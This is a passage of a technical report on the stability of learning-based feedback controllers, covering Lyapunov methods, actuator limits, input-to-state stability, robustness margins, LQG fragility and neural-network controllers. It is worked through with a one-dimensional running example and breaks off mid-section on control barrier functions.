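# Stability of Autonomous Systems That Learn: Keeping the Response Bounded When Parameters Change

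## What does it mean for a system under feedback control to be stable?

In control engineering, a system is stable if its response to a disturbance stays bounded. Stronger forms of stability also require the response to die away. In a system under feedback control, sensors measure what a machine is doing, and a controller uses the measurements to compute the machine's next input. Thermostats, autopilots and the balance controllers of walking robots all work this way. Feedback can steady a machine that would otherwise topple, but it can also make a steady machine unstable, because a correction that is too strong or too late adds to the error instead of removing it.

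Controllers increasingly follow rules produced by machine learning instead of an engineer's equations. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of conference sessions on such controllers. Neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) recur in the sessions' 182 papers, alongside the classical tools for proving stability. Once a learned controller is in use, the machine's parameters may differ from those of the machine that supplied the training data, because loads shift and parts wear. The controller's own parameters can also change as it continues to learn. The engineering problem is to keep the response bounded through both kinds of change, which requires exact definitions of "bounded" and "dies away".

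In this report, "autonomous" means self-directing, or operating without a person at the controls. In mathematics, the word describes equations that do not depend explicitly on time, and *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, uses it in that sense. A drone that retunes its own controller on a schedule is self-directing, but its equations change with time, so a mathematician would call them non-autonomous.

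### A system with one number

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes what the plant does next: for an aircraft, its attitude, speed and rates of rotation. The smallest useful example has a single number x as its state, which might be the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart, and it moves in steps:

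xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + buₜ + wₜ

Here t counts the steps, u is the input from the controller, b is the strength with which the input acts, and w is a disturbance such as a gust. Take b = 1. The controller, which people in machine learning call a policy, is the rule that turns measurements into inputs. Let it be u = −kx, with a single parameter k, the gain, that training would set. Putting the controller's rule into the plant's equation gives the closed loop, the two acting on each other as one system:

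xₜ₊₁ = (1.2 − bk)xₜ + wₜ

Without control (k = 0) or disturbance, the state grows by 20% each step. A tilt of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.44, and passes 38 after twenty steps. With k = 1, the state is multiplied by 0.2 each step, so the same tilt shrinks to 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008. The factor 1.2 − bk depends on both the plant (b) and the controller (k), so stability is a property of the closed loop and cannot be determined from the controller alone. A stability margin is how far b or k can change before the loop becomes unstable.

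The state x = 0 is an equilibrium, meaning that the loop stays there if undisturbed. Choosing zero loses no generality, since x can measure the distance from whatever state the operator wants. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, points out that many other goals reduce to the same problem. For example, a robot can be made to follow a path by driving the gap between robot and path to zero, and to repeat a cycle by requiring convergence to the cycle instead of to a point.

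### Stable, asymptotically stable, exponentially stable

An equilibrium is stable if the state stays within any chosen distance of it whenever the state starts close enough. In symbols, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x₀| < δ implies |xₜ| < ε at every later step. The definition does not require the state to return to the equilibrium. With k = 0.2 in the example, the factor is exactly 1, so a gust that moves the state to 0.5 leaves it there permanently. This loop is stable, but it would make a poor autopilot because it does not correct the disturbance.

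Asymptotic stability adds the return: the equilibrium is stable, and every trajectory that starts near enough converges to it. It is tempting to think that convergence alone would do. Dahleh and colleagues give a counterexample in the plane, with radius r and angle θ:

dr/dt = r(1 − r),  dθ/dt = sin²(θ/2)

Every trajectory except the one at the origin converges to the point r = 1, θ = 0. But the angle never decreases, so a state nudged slightly past θ = 0 has to travel all the way around the circle to return, however small the nudge. The point is therefore unstable, even though it attracts nearby trajectories. An aircraft that behaved this way would always recover, but a small disturbance could make it roll completely over first.

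Sontag calls the missing ingredient "small overshoot" and puts both requirements into one inequality:

|xₜ| ≤ β(|x₀|, t)

The function β is zero when its first argument is zero, increases with that argument, and shrinks to zero as t grows. Control theorists call such a function class KL. The inequality therefore limits the overshoot to at most β(|x₀|, 0) and forces the state to return to zero as t grows. In the running example, β(|x₀|, t) = 0.2ᵗ|x₀|.

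Exponential stability also requires a rate of convergence, with |xₜ| ≤ Cρᵗ|x₀| for some constant C of at least 1 and some ρ between 0 and 1. The running example satisfies this with C = 1 and ρ = 0.2. A loop that obeys xₜ₊₁ = xₜ/(1 + |xₜ|) converges too, but so slowly that no exponential bound holds for it. Starting from 1, it passes through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and reaches only 1/101 after a hundred steps. The running example, starting from the same point, falls below that level in three steps.

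When the plant and controller are linear and the state has several components, a matrix replaces the factor 0.2. The matrix simply scales certain vectors, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues. The loop is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1. In continuous time, the condition is that every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

### Lyapunov's direct method

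When the plant is nonlinear or the controller is a neural network, there is generally no formula for the trajectory and no single matrix to test. In 1892, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a method that doesn't require computing trajectories. It uses a function V of the state that, like an energy, is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and checks that V decreases over a single step from every state in a region.

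In the discrete-time form that Schoellig and colleagues state, V must lie between two increasing functions of the distance |x| from the equilibrium, both zero at zero and growing without limit. The change in V over one step is ΔV(x) = V(next x) − V(x). If ΔV ≤ 0 everywhere near the equilibrium, the equilibrium is stable. If ΔV ≤ −α(|x|), where α is another such increasing function, it is asymptotically stable. V is shaped like a bowl with the equilibrium at the bottom, so a state whose V never rises cannot climb past the contour on which it started. If V also drops by a definite amount at every point except the bottom, it cannot level off at a positive value, so the state must converge to the bottom.

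For the running example, take V = x². With k = 1 and no disturbance,

ΔV = (0.2x)² − x² = −0.96x²

which is negative everywhere except at zero, and asymptotic stability follows. Without control ΔV = 1.44x² − x² = +0.44x², and the "energy" climbs. With k = 0.2 it is zero: stable, with no return.

A function V together with its checked inequalities is a certificate of stability. Failure to find one is much weaker evidence of instability, because the chosen V may be poor. Dahleh and colleagues work through a pendulum with friction, using its mechanical energy as V. The energy falls at a rate proportional to the square of the speed, so the strict decrease fails at the top of each swing, where the speed is zero, although the pendulum obviously comes to rest. They first repair the proof by arguing that the pendulum cannot stay at zero speed unless it hangs straight down or stands straight up. They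 also give a different V, which mixes angle and speed and strictly decreases near the resting position. For large systems, finding a good V is the hard part, and one recent method is to train a neural network to serve as V (a neural Lyapunov function).

### When the input has a limit

Motors have a maximum torque and aircraft control surfaces a maximum deflection. Suppose the input in the running example cannot exceed 0.3 in size. The controller still computes −x, but once |x| passes 0.3 the actuator delivers only 0.3. For a positive state in that range,

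xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − 0.3

At x = 1.5 the growth of 0.3 cancels the push of 0.3, and the state stays put. Just below 1.5 the push is larger than the growth, so a state that starts at 1.4 falls to 1.38, then 1.356, and reaches the range of full control after fourteen steps. Above 1.5 the growth is larger, so a state that starts at 1.6 climbs to about 2.78 in the same fourteen steps and never comes back. Negative states mirror this, so the region of attraction, the set of starts from which the loop returns to its equilibrium, is |x| < 1.5. The equilibrium is now only locally stable, whereas without the limit the region was the whole line and the equilibrium was globally stable.

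No controller can widen this region, because at x = 1.5 the largest permitted push only holds the state in place. The plant and its actuator therefore set the boundary, whatever training does to k. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, explains that no controller with bounded authority can globally stabilise a plant that diverges when left alone. Limits on how fast an actuator moves have the same effect as limits on how far it moves. Stein simulated a controller for the X-29, a deliberately unstable research aircraft, under such rate limits. Small commands produced ordinary responses, but somewhat larger ones saturated the actuators, and with very little additional command the aircraft diverged. Stein also cites press reports that blamed the February 1989 crash of a prototype Saab Gripen on control laws that became unstable at the control surfaces' rate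 limits, with no hardware fault. The lecture recommends limiting the operator's commands and verifying that the worst outside disturbance cannot push the state out of its region of attraction.

The limit also prevents the loop from returning at a uniform rate. Starting from 1.49, it needs 27 steps to regain full control, and starting points closer to 1.5 can take arbitrarily long, so no single C and ρ cover the whole region. *Local stabilization of an unstable parabolic equation via saturated controls* (2019) states the general result that when the region of attraction is not the whole space, and the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous (a change in the state alters its motion by at most a fixed multiple of that change), convergence cannot be exponential over the entire region. An exponential guarantee can hold only on a smaller set, such as |x| ≤ 1.4, where the state shrinks by at least 1.4%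 at every step.

With several state variables, the true region of attraction rarely has a simple shape, so engineers prove convergence from a smaller set inside it. For example, V = x² decreases wherever 0 < |x| < 1.5, so any set of the form x² ≤ c with c below 2.25 lies within the area of decrease, and a trajectory that starts in the set can never leave it (the set is forward invariant). In higher dimensions, the whole contour of V has to fit inside the area of decrease, because the next step from a point where V decreases may land where V rises. *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* (2025) derives such a set for nonlinear plants with limited inputs, the overlap of a ball and an ellipsoid, and proves exponential convergence from every starting point in it.

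A system's geometry can limit its controller as much as a weak motor can. Sontag describes a shopping cart whose back wheels cannot slip sideways. The cart can reach any position and heading by manoeuvring. But a theorem of Roger Brockett's shows that no controller that is a continuous function of the state can stabilise it at a chosen spot, because the controller has to switch abruptly between turning left and turning right somewhere. A standard neural network that maps the state to the input is a continuous function, so it cannot stabilise the cart on its own, however much it is trained.

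### Disturbances that do not stop

Everything so far concerned a disturbance that strikes once and leaves the system alone. Wind keeps blowing, and under a steady push the state cannot be expected to reach zero. Input-to-state stability, a notion due to Sontag, replaces the return to equilibrium with a bound in two parts:

|xₜ| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(largest |w| so far)

The β term carries the effect of the starting state and fades. The γ term grows with the largest disturbance and is zero when there is none. For the running example without an input limit, adding up the fading effects of past disturbances gives

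|xₜ| ≤ 0.2ᵗ|x₀| + 1.25 max|w|

since 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25. Gusts of at most 0.1 can therefore hold the state no further than 0.125 from zero once the start has faded. Lyapunov's method carries over. With V = x² and a disturbance present, ΔV is at most −0.76x² + 1.2w², so V falls whenever the state is large compared with the disturbance. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, reports that a system is input-to-state stable if and only if some function V satisfies an inequality of this form.

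Asymptotic stability guarantees this property for linear systems but not for nonlinear ones. Sontag gives the example dx/dt = −arctan x + u. Without a disturbance, the state settles at zero from every starting point. But the restoring term never exceeds π/2, so a constant push larger than that drives the state to infinity. A less artificial example is a robot arm that rotates while its hand slides in and out. Under a standard controller, the arm settles at any fixed target, but certain bounded, moving targets excite a "nonlinear resonance" and the motion grows without bound. Tests that used only fixed targets would miss this problem. The input-limited version of the running example fails in a similar way. When the state starts at exactly zero, a constant disturbance of 0.25 moves it to 0.25, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.322, and it keeps growing.

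Input-to-state stability is also useful because a chain in which one such system feeds the next is itself input-to-state stable, so engineers can verify the parts separately. However, the definition requires only that some γ exist, and does not limit how large it can be. With k = 0.21, the closed-loop factor is 0.99, the constant rises from 1.25 to 100, and a steady push of 0.1 can hold the state at 10. Few operators would accept this loop, even though it satisfies the definition.

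Schoellig and colleagues also include errors in the plant's model in w, which is sound when those errors have a known bound. The effect of a wrong value of b has no known bound, because it adds (b − 1)u to w, and u grows with the state. Bounding w would therefore require a bound on the state, which is what the bound on w was supposed to provide. Changes in parameters therefore need a separate analysis.

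### No fixed target, or random noise

A drone that follows a car over rough ground never settles anywhere, and asking how far it is from equilibrium makes little sense. One can still ask whether its starting state matters in the long run. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, define incremental stability by comparing two trajectories x and x′ of the same system:

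|xₜ − x′ₜ| ≤ β(|x₀ − x′₀|, t)

The effect of the starting point fades along every trajectory. In the running example, the distance between two copies that meet the same gusts shrinks by a factor of five at each step, whatever the gusts are.

Incremental stability does not guarantee that trajectories stay bounded. If w grew by 1 every step, the two copies would still converge on each other while both grew without bound. Tran and colleagues therefore distinguish incremental stability from convergent dynamics, which requires a single bounded trajectory that attracts all the others. They also show that contraction, a condition on how the equations stretch small displacements, amounts to incremental stability with an exponential rate, provided the equations are smooth enough to differentiate.

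Two trajectories that reach the same equilibrium can move apart on the way. With the input limit in place, trajectories starting at 1.3 and 1.4 both return to zero, but after ten steps they are at about 0.26 and 0.88, six times as far apart as at the start. Someone comparing a simulated run with a real one from a slightly different start would see a large mismatch even though the loop is working as designed. Incremental input-to-state stability adds a term for differences in the disturbance, and Schoellig and colleagues recommend incremental properties like this one for comparing a model's predicted trajectory with the plant's actual one.

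Random noise calls for a different sort of guarantee. Let w be independent from step to step, with mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is Gaussian, it has no largest value, and the input-to-state bound is empty. Stochastic stability speaks of averages instead. The weakest version that Schoellig and colleagues define, mean-square boundedness, requires the expected value of x² to stay finite in the long run. A stronger one bounds the expected distance from equilibrium by a fading term plus a term that depends on the noise variance. The Lyapunov condition becomes a decrease in expectation. For the running example,

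expected ΔV = −0.96x² + σ²

and the long-run average of x² is σ²/0.96. With σ = 0.1 the state's typical distance from zero is about 0.102.

An average of this kind allows rare large excursions, and a loop that is only locally stable may not recover from one. Under Gaussian noise, the state in the input-limited example is certain to eventually leave |x| < 1.5 and fail to return, although with small σ this may take longer than any machine's working life. A claim of stochastic stability for a plant with limited actuators should therefore include a time span and a probability.

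### Other things called stability

In machine learning, "stability" also refers to properties of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, discusses stability in terms of loss spikes, which are sudden, short jumps in the training error. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) measures it by the share of twenty runs, identical except for their random seed, in which the loss rises more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous minimum and stays there for at least 600 steps. Training is also a dynamical system, but its state is the model's weights, its steps are training updates, and it does not include the plant. Whether the training loss fell smoothly therefore does not determine whether the resulting controller can keep an aircraft stable. Even within training, good final performance does not imply stability. *Training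 instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) reports that the models with the best final performance are often exceptionally fragile to small perturbations during training.

Statisticians use "stability" in yet another sense. A learning algorithm has uniform stability η if replacing any one sample in its training data changes the loss of the result by at most η on every possible test case. A small η means that performance on the training data is a fair guide to performance on new data. It does not mean that the learned controller stabilises the system it controls. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns k = 0.1 has η = 0, the best possible value, but leaves the running example growing by 10% a step.

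The two ideas are mathematically connected. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (Fabiani, 2026) compares two copies of a system whose learned components come from datasets that differ in one sample, and treats the difference between those components as a disturbance. If the system is incrementally stable with respect to such disturbances, and replacing a sample changes the learned component by a bounded amount, uniform stability follows. The system's sensitivity to the data then depends on how much one sample changes the learned component and how strongly the dynamics amplify that change. In Fabiani's experiments with optimisation methods, fast convergence and low sensitivity to the data proved to be separate design goals.

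## How much can the system's parameters change before its response becomes unacceptable?

A controller trained at one value of a plant parameter will eventually run at another. The closed loop must stay stable over the whole range of values the parameter may take, and its response must stay within a stated tolerance over that range, such as a limit on the error that a gust may cause. The tolerance is harder to meet than stability because the response worsens without limit as the loop approaches instability.

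### Tolerance and bare stability

The running example, xₜ₊₁ = (1.2 − bk)xₜ + wₜ, is stable while bk lies between 0.2 and 2.2, since the factor 1.2 − bk then lies between −1 and 1. If no disturbance exceeds a bound W, then once the effect of the starting state has faded,

|xₜ| ≤ W / (1 − |1.2 − bk|)

The loop therefore amplifies the disturbance bound by up to 1/(1 − |1.2 − bk|).

| bk | Factor 1.2 − bk | Amplification | Steps until a deviation falls below 1% |
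|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 1.7 | −0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 5 | 21 |
| 2.1 | −0.9 | 10 | 44 |

The loop in every row is stable, but an operator who caps the amplification at 2 can accept only the range from 0.7 to 1.7, half the width of the stable range.

The most damaging disturbance depends on which end of the range bk is near. At bk = 2 the factor is negative, so the state changes sign at every step, and gusts that alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 drive it to ±0.5. A steady push of 0.1 moves the same loop by less than 0.06, so a test with only steady wind would miss the larger response.

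Suppose training had settled on k = 2. With b = 1 the loop is stable, and it remains stable if b falls by 80%, but a rise of just over 10% destabilises it. A gain of k = 1.2 is better because it keeps the amplification at or below 2 while b varies by up to 42% in either direction, the widest symmetric range possible with a fixed gain. No fixed gain can meet the cap if b may triple, because the highest acceptable value of bk is only about 2.4 times the lowest. Requiring only stability would allow an elevenfold range.

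Since only the product bk matters, changes in the controller and changes in the plant count against the same allowance. If b may vary by 30% either way, the cap allows k to range from 1 to about 1.31. A learning update that moves k to 1.5 would keep the loop stable for every b in that range, but it would break the tolerance.

These figures don't account for a limit on the input. With the limit of 0.3 from the earlier example, growth cancels the largest push at x = 1.5b, so a 20% fall in b shrinks the region of attraction from |x| < 1.5 to |x| < 1.2. The loop with k = 1 is still stable near zero, with a factor of 0.4. A complete statement of the tolerance therefore also includes the starting states from which the loop has to recover.

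### Gain, phase and delay margins

Engineers measured how far a control loop was from instability long before anyone trained a controller. An engineer can cut the loop at the plant's input and feed in a sine wave, which passes through the plant and the controller and returns, usually with a different amplitude and a shift in time. If the wave returns with its original amplitude and exactly in step, the closed loop can sustain the oscillation without external input and is on the edge of stability.

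The gain margin is the range of factors that can multiply the loop's gain before the loop reaches that edge. For b = k = 1, it runs from 0.2 to 2.2. Engineers often quote these factors in decibels (20 times the base-10 logarithm), so the upper limit is 6.8 dB. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop tolerates at the frequency where the wave returns at its original size. The delay margin is the smallest added delay that brings the loop to the edge. Aircraft standards set minimum values for some of these margins.

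In the running example with b = k = 1, the wave that returns at its original size has a cycle of about 6.8 steps, and the phase margin is 53°. A lag of 53° in a cycle of that length is exactly one step. The equations confirm it. If the controller acts on the previous measurement instead of the current one, then

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − xₜ₋₁

and every solution other than zero oscillates forever, neither growing nor dying away. A neural network that needs one control period to compute its output adds just this delay. The delay also cuts the stable range of k from 0.2–2.2 to 0.2–1, so a loop with an ample gain margin in a simulator without delay may have no margin at all on the hardware.

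A system with a large phase margin can still have a small delay margin. For example, the plant dx/dt = u, whose state accumulates its input, has a phase margin of 90° under the controller u = −kx for every positive k. Without delay, the system stays stable however large k is. But its delay margin is π/(2k), which is 1.6 milliseconds at k = 1000 per second.

Margins are usually computed for one loop at a time, but simultaneous changes can destabilize a system even when each change is within its own margin. In the running example with k = 1, the loop stays stable if the growth factor rises from 1.2 to 1.9 while b stays at 1, or if b falls to 0.8 while the growth factor stays at 1.2. If both changes happen together, the closed-loop factor is 1.1 and the state diverges.

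Stability margins also depend on where they are measured. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) gives margins for controllers that suppress wing rock, an unwanted rolling oscillation of aircraft. At each input, the optimal controller tolerates any gain factor above 1/2 and a phase lag of 60°. Adding an observer that estimates disturbances does not change these input margins, but it introduces an upper gain limit of 32 dB, a factor of about 40, at the yaw-rate sensor. That limit is generous, but checking only the inputs would miss it.

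The phase figures in that analysis equal 2 arcsin(s/2), where s is the smallest distance between the loop's frequency response and the critical point −1. This formula gives a lower bound on the phase margin. In the running example, the bound is 32° and the true phase margin is 53°.

### One proof for a whole set of plants

A closed loop is robustly stable over a set of plants if it is stable for every plant in the set. One can prove this with a separate Lyapunov function for each plant, or with a single function V that decreases whichever plant is present. The single function also proves stability for a plant whose parameters change during operation.

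Two loops can each have a Lyapunov function without sharing one. For example, one loop sends the state (x, y) to (2y, 0), and a second sends it to (0, 2x). Each brings every state to zero within two steps, so each has its own Lyapunov function. But if the plant alternates between them, (0, 1) becomes (2, 0) and then (0, 4), and the state quadruples every two steps. The loops have no common Lyapunov function V, because V would have to decrease along a trajectory that grows without bound.

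The difficulty disappears when there is only one state variable. For k = 1, the function V = x² changes by ((1.2 − b)² − 1)x² in each step, which is negative for every b between 0.2 and 2.2. With more state variables, requiring a common V can be too strict, because a loop whose plant parameters are unknown but fixed may be stable for all their possible values even if no common V exists. The usual search also considers only quadratic functions, so it can prove stability in even fewer cases.

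### The small-gain condition

The small-gain condition makes it possible to treat a wrong value of b as a disturbance, even though its effect grows with the state. Write b = 1 + δ and keep k = 1. The closed loop becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 0.2xₜ + (wₜ − δxₜ)

The nominal loop amplifies whatever stands in the brackets by at most 1.25. Let X be the largest |x| once the start has faded. Then

X ≤ 1.25(W + |δ|X)

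If 1.25|δ| is less than 1, the terms in X can be collected on one side:

X ≤ 1.25W / (1 − 1.25|δ|)

The loop is therefore stable for |δ| < 0.8. By the same formula, the tolerance is |δ| ≤ 0.3, which keeps the amplification at or below 2. In general, if two stable systems feed each other and the product of their gains is less than 1, the combined loop is stable.

The small-gain condition depends only on the size of the model error, so the error may vary with time or include dynamics that the model left out, such as a flexing wing. Because the condition ignores the error's sign, it guarantees stability only for δ between −0.8 and 0.8, although the true stable range is −0.8 to 1.2. With many uncertain parameters, the condition can miss much more of the stable range, because it allows for combinations of errors that the physical plant cannot produce.

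The condition suits learned models because often little is known about their errors beyond a bound on their size. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (2020) uses it to analyse controllers designed from an estimated plant. The product of the model error and the gain of the optimal loop from measurement errors to control inputs must be below 1/5. This limit is stricter than the small-gain theorem's limit of 1 because the analysis also has to bound the loss in performance.

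### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margins

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is an optimal controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared state deviations and squared control effort. In continuous time, with every state variable measured, it has the same comfortable margins quoted above for the wing-rock controller: any gain factor above 1/2, and 60° of phase.

Most machines measure only part of their state. The standard remedy is a Kalman filter, which runs a model of the plant and corrects its estimates with each noisy measurement. Feeding those estimates to the regulator gives the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal for a linear plant with Gaussian noise. However, Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that this controller has no guaranteed stability margins.

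The proof is an example with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

Here y is the only measurement, v is sensor noise and m is the strength of the input. The controller assumes m = 1. Its cost function is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and s is the intensity of the noise w relative to v. The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both estimates by d = 2 + √(4 + s) times the error in the predicted measurement. One condition for stability, read off the closed loop's characteristic polynomial, is

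m < 1 + 1/(df)

With q = s = 60, d and f both equal 10, and a 1% rise in the input strength brings the loop to the edge of instability. Larger values of q and s make the tolerated rise as small as one likes. Smaller values increase it, but never above 6.25%, because d and f cannot fall below 4.

The weakness comes from the filter's model. When m differs from 1, the filter mispredicts the effect of every input, and the controller reacts to the wrong estimate. High gains amplify the error. Doyle observed that the margins shrink as the design penalizes control effort less or assumes stronger noise in the plant, although engineers had been using both settings informally to make their designs less sensitive. Margins can also vanish this way for plants that are stable on their own.

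*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version of the example. The optimal controller for this version tolerates gain factors from 0.9802 to 1.0007 and a phase shift of up to 0.07°, so an actuator 0.1% stronger than modelled would destabilise the system. A reinforcement-learning algorithm that minimised the same cost on an exact simulator would move towards this controller, and its reward would not show how small these margins are.

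Doyle's result rules out a guarantee that holds for all LQG designs, but individual designs may still be robust. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) derives a positive amount of model error that any given LQG loop tolerates. The amount depends on how close the nominal loop is to instability and how much its transients grow before they decay. Designers have to work it out case by case, as Doyle advised.

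The guarantee for fully measured plants holds only in continuous time, but digital controllers, including nearly all learned ones, work in discrete time. In the running example, as the weight r on control effort approaches zero, the optimal gain approaches 1.2 and the largest tolerable gain factor approaches 2.2/1.2, or about 1.8. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-state plant that tolerates almost no change when r is small. Increasing the input strength by a fraction 2√r is enough to destabilise the optimal loop, and at r = 0.0001 that is an increase of 2%.

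Lee and colleagues also connect fragility to the amount of data a learner needs. They study algorithms that turn recorded trajectories into a linear controller and prove a lower bound on how far that controller falls short of the optimum. The bound is proportional to H/(I·N), where H measures how sharply the cost rises when the controller relies on a slightly wrong parameter, I is the information about that parameter in one trajectory, and N is the number of trajectories.

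In this version of Doyle's example, r sets both the weight on control effort and the sensor noise, and H grows as r to the power −3/2. Reducing r from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore multiplies the data requirement by about a thousand, while the cost of the optimal controller hardly changes. If every state is measured, the same reduction increases H only about tenfold. Better sensors make the learning problem harder here because they make the optimal controller more aggressive. The bound holds for any algorithm of this kind, so giving the controller a longer history of measurements does not avoid it.

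More data cannot correct a model with the wrong structure. Lee and colleagues consider a learner that estimates one entry of the plant's input matrix from data but assumes a value for another that is wrong by ε. The excess cost settles near ε²H no matter how many trajectories the learner collects. The same problem arises when the plant changes after the data were gathered. One old remedy is to design the filter for more noise than the plant has, which makes the controller less aggressive. This sacrifices some performance on the nominal plant, but the trade is usually worthwhile in a fragile design.

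### Parameter ranges for a neural controller

For small deviations, a neural controller's slope at the equilibrium acts as the gain k, but the slope changes farther out, so no single k describes the whole controller. We therefore replace the network with a range of possible gains and require stability for all of them.

Take the smallest possible network, u = −tanh x, in the running example. For 0 < |x| ≤ 1, the ratio of tanh x to x lies between 0.76 and 1. Each step therefore has the form

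xₜ₊₁ = (1.2 − bg)xₜ + wₜ

where g is somewhere between 0.76 and 1 and may differ from step to step. Without disturbances, V = x² decreases for every such g if b lies between about 0.27 and 2.2, so the loop returns to zero from any start within |x| ≤ 1. The cap of 2 on amplification is again much stricter. For disturbances of at most 0.5, this analysis guarantees the cap only for b between 0.92 and 1.7. The nominal plant meets it, but a 10% loss of actuator strength already falls outside the guarantee.

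A simpler description of a network is its Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. This limits how steep the network can be but not the direction of its slope. In the running example a Lipschitz constant alone proves nothing, since a network that always outputs zero satisfies any limit and leaves the state growing by 20% a step. The bound becomes useful when a known linear controller does the stabilising and the network adds a correction N(x), with N(0) = 0. For u = −x + N(x) and no disturbance,

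|xₜ₊₁| ≤ (|1.2 − b| + bL)|xₜ|

With L = 0.5, the bracket stays below 1 for b between 0.4 and about 1.47. The same calculation can give a limit on L for a known range of b. If b may vary by 10% either way, any correction with L below 0.77 is acceptable, and a designer can impose that limit during training. If the sign of the correction is also known, so that N(x)/x always lies between 0 and 0.5, the upper limit on b rises from 1.47 to 2.2.

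For larger networks, quadratic constraints express such knowledge neuron by neuron. Let v be the input to an activation function and φ its output, both measured from their values at the equilibrium. If φ always lies between the lines αv and βv, then

(φ − αv)(φ − βv) ≤ 0

Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, combine these constraints with a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx. For any values the network can produce, the negative of each constraint's left-hand side is at least zero. The method multiplies each of these negated left-hand sides by a non-negative weight and adds the results to the change in V. If the total is negative for all non-zero combinations of states and activation outputs, V must fall in the actual loop. A solver searches for the matrix P and the weights together.

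Zhang and Xu apply this to linear plants in which every entry of the matrices A and B (the counterparts of 1.2 and b) has its own interval. They rewrite the inequality to be linear in A and B. If the inequality holds at every corner of the set, where each entry takes its lowest or highest value, it holds for every A and B in the set. The same P therefore works for all the plants, and the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 lies inside each plant's region of attraction.

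The number of corners can reach 2 to the power n(n + m) for n states and m inputs. With one input, the maximum is 64 corners for two states and more than a million for four. Zhang and Xu therefore derive three relaxed conditions that avoid listing the corners, and prove that all three succeed or fail on the same problems.

The method assumes that the network outputs zero at the equilibrium, which keeps the equilibrium in place for every plant in the set. A drone that picks up a parcel violates this assumption, because hovering now takes more thrust. Its control loop may remain stable but settle at the wrong height, so the shift in equilibrium needs a separate tolerance.

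Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, study nonlinear plants whose parameters vary within bounds. Their approach, also based on Lyapunov's method, aims to certify that the loop is stable and to identify a set of starting states that is both safe and stabilising.

The accuracy of an analysis that relies on a Lipschitz constant depends on the estimate of that constant, which is usually an upper bound and can be far too high. A common method multiplies together the largest stretching factor of each layer, which ignores cancellation between neurons. For example, the network tanh x − tanh x always outputs zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but this method gives 2.

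Such overestimates can prevent a proof of stability. Suppose the correction N in the running example has a true Lipschitz constant of 0.3. With that value, the inequality above guarantees stability for b between about 0.29 and 1.69. With an upper bound of 0.9 for the same network, it doesn't guarantee stability for any value of b.

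## Why is stability a separate requirement from safety and optimality?

Specifications for autonomous machines often leave out stability. A typical specification requires the machine to avoid certain states, such as collisions, and to maximize reward or minimize a cost function. A controller can meet either requirement and still leave the closed loop unstable even when every plant parameter has its nominal value, in which case there is no stability margin to measure.

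### Safe but not stable

"Safety" here means only that the state never enters a forbidden set (constraint safety). Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, borrow a distinction from computer science, where safety means that bad things never happen and liveness means that good things eventually happen. Asymptotic stability is a liveness property because it requires the state to eventually return to equilibrium.

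Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside the permitted set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s gives a test for forward invariance, the property that no trajectory leaves the set. For smooth h with a non-zero gradient on the boundary, the set is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any boundary point. A control barrier function extends this test to the interior. At every state there must be some input for which

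dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set, the state may head for the boundary quickly. The permitted speed of approach shrinks as h does, and it reaches zero at the boundary. Nothing in the condition makes the state return to an equilibrium.

The running example shows how weak the condition is. Let the permitted states be |x| ≤ 1, and let the controller apply no input unless the next state would leave this set, in which case it applies just enough to keep that state on the boundary. A tilt of 0.1 grows by 20% a step until it reaches 1 at the thirteenth step, where a constant input of −0.2 holds it. The set is forward invariant even though zero is an unstable equilibrium.

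A Lyapunov function can also prove constraint safety, since its contours confine the state. But the same proof requires that the state never move outward across any smaller contour. A drone allowed to roam a whole room could then never move to a higher contour, even far from the walls. Ames and colleagues therefore consider Lyapunov conditions too strict for constraint safety.

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, trained a neural controller that was provably safe but tracked poorly. Their plant was a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its state is the distance d from a straight path and the heading error θ:

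dd/dt = sin θ,  dθ/dt = −u

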